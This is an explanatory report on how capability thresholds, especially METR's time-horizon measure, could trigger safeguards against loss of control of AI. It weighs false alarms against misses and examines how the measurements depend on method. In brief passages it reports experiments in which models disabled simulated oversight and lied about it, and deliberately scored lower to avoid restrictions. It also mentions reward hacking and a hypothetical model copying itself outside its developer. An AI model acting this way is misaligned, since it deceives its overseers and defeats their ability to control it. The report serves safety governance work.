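# One capability number or several: choosing what triggers safeguards against loss of control of AI

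## What a safeguard trigger has to do

Companies that build advanced AI models, and some governments that regulate them, have adopted rules that if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place. A *safeguard* is a measure that reduces risk, such as tighter security around the model's files, closer monitoring, a restricted release or a pause in development. A *trigger* is a rule stating which measurement or finding requires a developer or regulator to apply a safeguard, and the *threshold* is the level of that measurement at which the safeguard is required. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses at length a rule that a developer may release a model able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction only if users cannot get that help from it.

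Developers write triggers for weapons and also for *loss of control*, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Definitions differ on how bad the situation must be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, keep the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot which gets around one of its own restrictions technically qualifies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, sort cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict"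 loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A trigger aimed at deviation would fire constantly, and nobody could check one aimed only at the strict degree against experience, so costly safeguards make sense from the bounded degree upward.

Much safety regulation follows accidents, but an accident involving loss of control of AI might leave nobody able to apply the lesson, and the safeguards can take years to build. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Tying the trigger to capability is one way to handle this dilemma, because people who disagree about timing can accept the same rule. Karnofsky notes that someone who expects a dangerous ability soon will expect safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in the distant future, or never, will expect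 the rule to require little more than testing. A developer can also plan backwards from the date it expects to cross the threshold.

Capability is a compromise measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares it with training compute and risk. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. Risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, is what matters, and American aviation sets limits on it, such as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. Nobody can yet produce estimates of AI risk that are reliable enough to use this way. The paper therefore recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when they decide about a model.

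### From an ability to an action

A safeguard trigger connects a danger to a safeguard through a real-world ability, a test used as a proxy for that ability, a threshold on the test, and an action taken when the threshold is reached. A hypothetical example shows how each of these four parts can fail.

A developer worries that a model might copy itself to computers outside the company and keep running there. Its staff build 40 tasks in a sealed network, such as renting a server, moving the model's files and restarting the model. Of these tasks, 14 involve passing identity checks. If a model completes 30 of the 40 tasks, the company will move the model's files to a more secure system and require human approval for every outside connection.

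A trigger may test for the wrong ability. If a model with broad permissions does its damage inside the company's own network and never leaves it, even a perfect test of self-copying would give no warning.

A test may understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may complete only 22 tasks because the testers gave it a clumsy prompt and no web browser, when it would have completed 35 with better tools. This is a failure of *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Conversely, a model that has memorised published solutions may complete 33 tasks and then fail on an unfamiliar system.

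The threshold may be too high. The staff chose 30 tasks because three quarters sounded strict, but a model that can pay a person to pass the identity checks needs only the other 26. That model is dangerous four tasks before it reaches the threshold.

Finally, the action may fail. A model may complete 31 tasks and set off the trigger while the secure system is still nine months from completion. Or the system may be ready and keep out thieves, but not address the danger from a model already running inside it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards, one of which is safeguards that do not match a model's actual capabilities or autonomy. It connects that hazard to more kinds of loss than any other. Test results should also guide decisions beyond security. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) includes whether and how to train the model,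 whether and how to deploy it, and what to report to others.

The second link has already failed in practice. Anthropic (2026), a developer that adopted capability thresholds in 2023, reports that its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such easy tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says that it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

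*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a partial remedy called the "limit eval", which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be safe, but the developer would have no practical way to show it, and so should act as though the model probably has the ability. Easier tests are still useful, because failure on a prerequisite is evidence that the model would fail the full task.

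### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can be wrong in two ways. It can fail to fire before the danger arrives (a *miss*), or it can fire for a model that does not pose the danger (a *false alarm*).

A miss mostly harms people outside the company, who had no part in the decision. A false alarm first burdens the developer with safeguards, delay and ground lost to rivals, and then makes users wait for a helpful product. It also makes people less likely to believe later warnings. Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions of loss of control invite "crying wolf", after which people may dismiss a real case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses thresholds for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that different parties will tolerate different amounts of each error.

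How many false alarms are worth one avoided miss? Karnofsky suggests that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits they delay. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, D the damage if it is, e the fraction of that damage the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. They are worth applying when p × e × D is greater than C, that is, when

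p > C / (e × D).

Suppose a threat could cause a loss of $100 billion, one of the magnitudes Karnofsky uses to pick out threats, and safeguards costing $2 billion would prevent half of that loss. The trigger should then fire once the probability of danger passes 4%, because above that point the expected savings exceed the cost of the safeguards. The rule is a good one even though most alarms at that level will be false. However, the inputs are guesses, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on human extinction.

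A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss but the whole cost of the safeguards would wait longer to apply them, until the probability reached 40%. This matters in practice because the developer usually runs the test. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic gave perverse incentives as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Reaching the higher thresholds would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached them.

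### Capability, propensity and jagged profiles

A model's *capability* is what it is able to do, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do. According to Bengio and colleagues, severe loss of control requires both, along with a deployment that gives the model the access and opportunity to cause harm. A malicious user can supply the intent in the case of weapons, but in loss of control it usually has to come from the model's own tendencies, which a capability threshold does not measure.

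Most triggers still use capability, and the experiments Bengio and colleagues review suggest why. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A tendency that depends so heavily on the wording of an instruction is hard to certify in advance. Propensity can also distort measurements of capability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A trigger based on capability alone treats every capable model as one that might misbehave, so it will produce false alarms. These seem acceptable while tests of propensity remain this weak.

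Capability consists of several abilities. Bengio and colleagues list seven that bear on loss of control, including acting autonomously, deceiving people, evading oversight and replicating. They say experts disagree about which combination, or what level, would be enough to cause it. A model's *capability profile* is its level on each such ability. The profile is *jagged* when the model is far stronger in some abilities than in others, relative to people. In 2025, leading models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

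Averages are risky because a model's abilities can be uneven. Suppose an evaluator scores six abilities from 0 to 100, with 50 for a typical professional. One model scores 50 on all six. Another scores 90 at breaking into computer systems and 42 on each of the other five. Both average 50, so neither would activate safeguards triggered by an average of 60.

### Criteria for judging a trigger

Seven properties matter when comparing triggers.

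| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Validity | The measure rises and falls with the ability that makes a model dangerous. |
| Coverage | The measure registers each ability that could bring the danger about, even in a model that is weak elsewhere. |
| Precision | Repeated measurements agree closely enough to place a model above or below the threshold. |
| Lead time | The trigger fires long enough before the danger arrives for the safeguard to be ready. |
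| Resistance to gaming | Neither the developer nor the model can lower the score while keeping the ability. |
| Ease of explanation | Officials and the public can understand what the measure means and why the threshold sits where it does. |
| Ease of enforcement | Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a crossing has consequences. |

No measure does well on every requirement for a safeguard trigger. Training compute, which early regulations used, comes close on the practical ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as easy to calculate, hard to circumvent, available before training starts and open to outside verification. But compute is only indirectly linked to risk. It tracks a model's prediction error, which tracks capability, which tracks risk, and each link is imperfect. Improvements made after the main training run can also raise capability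 as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. *Training Compute Thresholds* sensibly concludes that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements. Compute can be used to select models for testing, but a measure more closely tied to the danger should determine which ones need expensive safeguards.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that developers' own thresholds, by contrast, lie nearer to the harm but often rest on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Developers also word their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other.

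Lead time also trades off against precision. A developer can gain time by leaving a buffer, acting when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. Noisier tests require a wider buffer, and a wider buffer triggers safeguards for more harmless models.

### Three designs

The simplest design uses a *headline number*, a single figure that stands for a model's overall capability. The leading candidate is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model is predicted to finish at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best argument for a headline number is that people can extend its trend to estimate when models will reach a threshold, more directly than the other designs allow. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a developer whose threshold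 was two doublings away would have about 14 months to prepare.

A *composite index* computes one score from many benchmark results. Its main attraction is durability. A single benchmark becomes less useful when its questions leak into training data, or when the best models all score near the top and it no longer distinguishes them. An index can replace that benchmark with a harder one while keeping its scale, and a fluke or a trick on one benchmark changes the total only a little.

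The third design, a *checklist of thresholds*, gives each dangerous capability its own threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve developers' policies it surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The argument for a checklist is that AI capabilities are jagged, meaning that a model can be much better at some tasks than at others. The model that scored 90 at breaking into computers would cross the threshold for that capability whatever its other scores, and developers can match the safeguard to the capability. However, a checklist depends on its writers having thought of the right capabilities. Karnofsky's has six entries, which cover weapons, persuasion, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but not the ability to evade human oversight.

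## Measuring one headline number: the task-completion time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon in March 2025 because ordinary benchmarks could not compare models from different years. On any test hard enough to challenge today's models, the 2019 model GPT-2 would get almost nothing right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead graded tasks by how long they take a skilled person, from one second to about 30 hours, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This puts old and new models on one scale, measured in human working time.

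### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks that a computer program can score. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours each. The longer tasks include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes about nine minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.

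METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), so a slow worker raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable time for a task, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

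METR then connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. Staff tune the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total. They search the results for *reward hacks*, in which the model gets a passing score without doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

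Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people seconds, and succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the curve slopes down from near 100% towards zero. It is a *logistic* curve, the S-shape that statisticians commonly use for pass-or-fail outcomes, and it uses the logarithm of human time, so that the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from one hour to two. The equation that METR gives for the probability of success is equivalent to

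P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and P is one half, whatever the value of β. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that many variants of one puzzle cannot dominate the result. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

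horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, an online forum thread, quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80%, 1/p − 1 equals 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives β ≈ 0.81. Together, h and β determine the whole curve. GPT-5 should have about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one, and its 90% horizon should be about nine minutes. The formula puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

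Anyone who sets a trigger in hours has to choose a success rate. An employer may care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one if mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. Loss of control may call for a lower rate, since a model that gets past a security measure only one time in ten will probably succeed eventually if it can keep trying unnoticed. GPT-5's 10% horizon is about 34 hours, some fifteen times its headline figure. This estimate is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

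### What the hours refer to

A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that the model can work for two hours without supervision. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. One model might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, while another runs all night and fails a ten-minute one. The difference matters for safeguards because a developer can limit how long a model runs between human checks, but that limit doesn't change what the model is able to do.

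The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This dependence between steps is the main reason to think that the horizon bears on loss of control at all, because a model that copied itself to outside computers and kept itself running there would have to carry out a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

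The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in how difficult they are for the model. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be completely reliable at a particular two-hour task, including a dangerous one.

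The person in the definition is a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer seeing the project for the first time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to make some repairs to it. If that ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between two and eight hours for someone who already knew the code.

### From fifty minutes to a work week

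Kwa and colleagues derived the seven-month doubling time from 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate.

The paper mentioned that growth might have sped up in 2024, and later measurements supported this. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By then the measurements had begun to reach the upper limit of the task suite, because most of its tasks took people eight hours or less.

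In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of about 230 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. The added long tasks made the estimates more precise. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so METR used estimates for the others. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent analysis of the release, reports that the horizon doubled every four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. At the midpoint of 3.5 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

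Within weeks, the new suite was too easy to measure the newest models precisely. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because estimating the length at which a model fails half the time requires many failures, and the model passed most of the tasks. The suite had few very long tasks that it might have failed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

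METR replaced the suite again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks, called TH2, include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two main findings: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

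| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | upper end 2.3 times the estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
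| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | a round figure, with no range attached |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra deserves caution because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Still, it is close to what people could have predicted. METR published its result for Opus 4.5, about five hours, eleven months before the November update. Doubling that every seven months gives 15 hours by November. Doubling it every 3.5 months, the pace *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated in early 2026, gives 44 hours, close to GPT-6 Astra's figure of a 40-hour work week. One success on a changed set of tasks is weak evidence for the faster trend, but the slower trend's prediction was far too low.

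### The case for a number in hours

An official who has never heard of a benchmark can understand that the best AI models went from tasks of under an hour to tasks of a week in twenty months, but would need a briefing to make sense of a rise from 61% to 74% on some examination. Even *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which argues that the time-horizon plot badly overstates what AI can do in real workplaces, calls the plot one of the clearest ways to communicate that AI was growing exponentially. This clarity is a practical advantage for a trigger, because a rule that costs a company billions of dollars, or delays a product people want, needs the support of people who will never read the technical report.

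METR's plot resembles the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. Both make an abstract worry easy to follow by showing one quantity rising over many years. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot the most famous chart in AI. It has reached policy debate largely through forecasts. The AI 2027 scenario, which describes AI overtaking human abilities within a few years, draws on the same idea of task length, and Bengio and colleagues cite the doubling time in a report written for governments. METR's measure is less consistent than the Keeling Curve's, because a part per million of carbon dioxide is the same in every decade, while METR has had to change its tasks twice in under two years. The newest part of METR's line also rests mostly on estimated human times.

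People can misunderstand the time horizon even though its units are familiar. Besides the confusion over unsupervised running time, Newsroom America's account of the November update gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, when it was seven. A company or agency that adopts a threshold in hours would do well to publish the definition of the time horizon beside it.

A percentage score stops at 100, but the time horizon can keep rising as long as METR can write longer tasks, so it can be used to compare models across years. A regulator could set a threshold years before any model came near it and keep the same wording.

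The best reason to prefer the horizon to other single figures is that its trend is regular. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It later found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting points. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So the faster pace is probably not just a product of METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI adds that progress on work whose correctness is hard to check may not have sped up as much. Consistent with this, models still fall short of people in METR's tests of judgment.

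A single figure is also hard to explain away. Suppose a developer promises to apply a safeguard when a model's 50% horizon reaches 80 hours, and METR then measures 95 hours. The developer has to admit that the promise applies or dispute the method, which METR has published along with its analysis code. If the promise depended on a dozen thresholds instead, the developer could argue that one test was unrepresentative, another was irrelevant to the danger, and a third result fell just short. It also helps to have an outside organisation do the measuring, since Anthropic has admitted that its old policy gave it reasons not to declare a threshold crossed.

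This argument depends on how precise the number is. If a company had set its threshold at 20 hours, it could have used the range for Opus 4.6 to argue that the model might be at five hours, while its critics argued that it might be at 60. The rule has to state in advance whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to one end of the range. Using the upper end would be more cautious, and it would give the developer a reason to pay for longer tasks and more human timings, since better data would bring the upper end down.

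### From a threshold in hours to a date

The horizon's regular growth lets a planner convert a threshold into a date. If the best model's horizon is now h hours, the threshold is H hours and the doubling time is d months, then

months until the threshold = d × log₂(H / h).

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings still to go. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month of work, 167 hours, and expected models to reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting instead from 40 hours in November 2026, 167 hours is 2.06 doublings away. At 3.6 months each, that takes 7.4 months, so the date is July 2027, more than a year before the early end of the original forecast. The same calculation for other doubling times, and for a threshold of a work year (2,000 hours, or 5.64 doublings), gives these dates:

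| Doubling time | Horizon of one work month | Horizon of one work year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

Errors in the starting value have little effect on the projected dates. If the true horizon today is 20 hours instead of 40, every date comes one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months on the current trend. Even a tenfold error would shift the dates by only about a year. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on more distant thresholds. If the doubling time is seven months instead of 3.6, the work-month threshold comes seven months later and the work-year threshold nineteen months later.

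This favours the time horizon as a planning tool, because the doubling time is steadier than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons changed much more. The growth rate can still change over time, however well it is measured. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling. It argued that developers had made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that these gains would become expensive once such training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November result shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

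Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later she judged the forecast much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours. She had known about the faster recent trend but had only partly allowed for it.

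The faster pace leaves developers less time to prepare. Two doublings took 14 months on the original trend and now take a little over seven. If a secure system takes nine months to build, a company that starts only when it is two doublings from its threshold will finish nearly two months after crossing it.

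## Checking how much the time horizon depends on method

A safeguard plan based on the time horizon uses two numbers, the horizon and its doubling time. To measure them, METR must choose which tasks to use, which people to time, what success rate to require and what curve to fit, and other reasonable choices would give different results. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so it shifts projected dates only a little. An error that grows with task length matters more because it also changes the doubling time.

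### The choice of tasks

METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its January 2026 suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so whichever kind of problem happened to be common at a given length had a lot of influence on the estimate. To measure this effect, METR draws random samples from its tasks, leaving some out and counting others more than once, and fits the curve again each time. It publishes the middle 95% of the results as its interval. The interval has often run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, and has been wider for the newest models. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR said it could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

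The change of suite that month showed how much the time horizon depends on the mix of tasks. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and remeasured some existing models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a developer had set a threshold at three hours, the update alone would have put GPT-5 over it. Because the estimates fell for the GPT-4 models and rose for recent ones, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it accepts this in exchange for a better suite.

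A few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from leaving out the five RE-Bench problems. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks. Most likely, Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, and the suite happened to contain several long ones.

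The suite also had a ceiling on the horizons it could measure. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. More than six months passed between METR's notice about the ceiling and its first TH2 results. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it more than tripled in that time. A model could have crossed a 40-hour threshold that summer without METR's public test being able to confirm it.

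The time horizon also depends on how tidy the tasks are. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer program scores the results. In the original suite, no task involved other agents, few penalized a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely changed unless the model changed them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result. A model evading human control would face people who respond to what it does, and one mistake could expose it. A horizon measured on tidy tasks therefore probably overstates how long an operation of this kind the model could complete. If the horizon is used as a trigger, this error leads to false alarms rather than misses.

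The longer and more open-ended tasks in TH2 partly fixed this, and METR can again place the best models on the scale. But paying several people to attempt a longer task costs more, which makes real human timings harder to get. Kinniment and colleagues describe model capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their post.

### How long people take

METR estimates how long tasks take from successful attempts only. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them more than six hours, but METR leaves the attempt out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR also averages times using the geometric mean, and says an ordinary average would make task times about 25% longer. Timing experts would instead make them shorter, because METR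 times newcomers, who take longer than people who know the job.

Each of these conventions has little effect on the trend, because it changes old and new models' horizons by roughly similar factors. But they matter a great deal for interpreting a single figure such as "40 hours".

Missing human times are a bigger problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite. METR compared such estimates with the times people later recorded on the same tasks, and calculated that 80% fall within a factor of four of the true length. A single timed attempt is not much more accurate, with a corresponding factor of about three. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, since some are in that group only because someone overestimated their length.

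To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and says the true reduction could be anything from nothing to 60%. The correction hardly changed the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, so noisy times may have made recent growth look somewhat faster than it was.

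Witkin thinks the human data are too poor to use. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with around three successful timings per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on a task could earn the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most contractors earned more by working slowly. Witkin also rejects the usual defence that errors in the human times don't affect the trend. If the contractors lacked expertise mainly on the long tasks, using specialists would reduce the times for those tasks more than for the short ones, and the doubling time would grow.

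METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but its January note covers much of the same ground. In it, METR defends its choices about human times as reasonable and says consistency mattered most. METR also points out that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would not change the doubling time much. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If specialists matched the contractors on the shortest tasks but worked five times faster on the longest, the range would shrink by 2.3 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to about eight and a half.

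The recent trend is less certain because it covers a shorter period. The best published horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is 5.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.6 months. The next table shows how that doubling time changes if METR has overestimated how long the longest tasks take but got the short ones right.

| Overestimate of the longest tasks | Corrected horizon, November 2026 | Doubling time since March 2025 |
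|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 3.6 months |
| Twofold | 20 hours | 4.4 months |
| Fivefold | 8 hours | 6.1 months |

A fivefold error would remove most of the apparent acceleration. In its January note, METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar warning about the acceleration in 2025. But real progress could also have been faster than the chart shows. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the recorded times for those tasks are too short.

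METR calculates its intervals as though the human times were exact, and Witkin expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included it, the intervals widened by 14%. That increase covers random differences between people, but the complaint about recruitment and pay concerns a bias shared by the whole group. A shared bias as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Witkin has a good case for treating the hours as rough units. The case for discarding the measure is weaker, because an error of 2.3 times moves a planner's dates by a little over four months.

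A different use of the human data shows how fragile comparisons with people can be. METR's contractors failed at many tasks, and a curve fitted to their results falls to a 50% success rate at a task length of 98 minutes, which is shorter than for GPT-5. Their success declines more slowly with task length than GPT-5's, so the two curves cross at about four and a half hours. Some analysts have proposed this crossing point as an alternative time horizon, meaning the longest task on which the model is more reliable than people. Up to late 2025, it doubled every 1.9 months. With Opus 4.5, it jumped to 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, because the model's curve ran almost parallel to the human one.

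METR regards its contractors as poorly motivated for this purpose. Their curve implies that they would complete 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would complete 50%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes, below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model with a much shorter 50% horizon. A number that depends this much on how motivated the contractors were can't be used to trigger a safeguard. METR's fixed success rate avoids the problem because it requires data on how long people take, but not on how often they fail.

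### The success rate

If a model has a 50% horizon of 161 minutes and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes, METR's formula gives a β (the steepness of the curve) of about 0.84 and a 98% horizon of about 95 seconds. The same model's horizon could therefore be reported as nearly three hours, half an hour or a minute and a half, depending on the success rate chosen. METR notes that some work, where failure is costly and hard to detect, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

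The choice between 50% and 80% makes little difference to the trend, because both horizons have grown at similar rates. The 98% horizon, however, can rank models differently. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Combined with its 50% horizon of 12 hours, the same formula gives a 98% horizon of about one minute. Taken literally, this would make Opus 4.6 less reliable on very short tasks than the model with a 161-minute headline horizon, even though its own headline horizon is more than four times as long.

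METR distrusts such results because its curve has only two adjustable values, so the top, middle and bottom cannot be fitted separately and a change in one place shifts the others. If a model improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can go down. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

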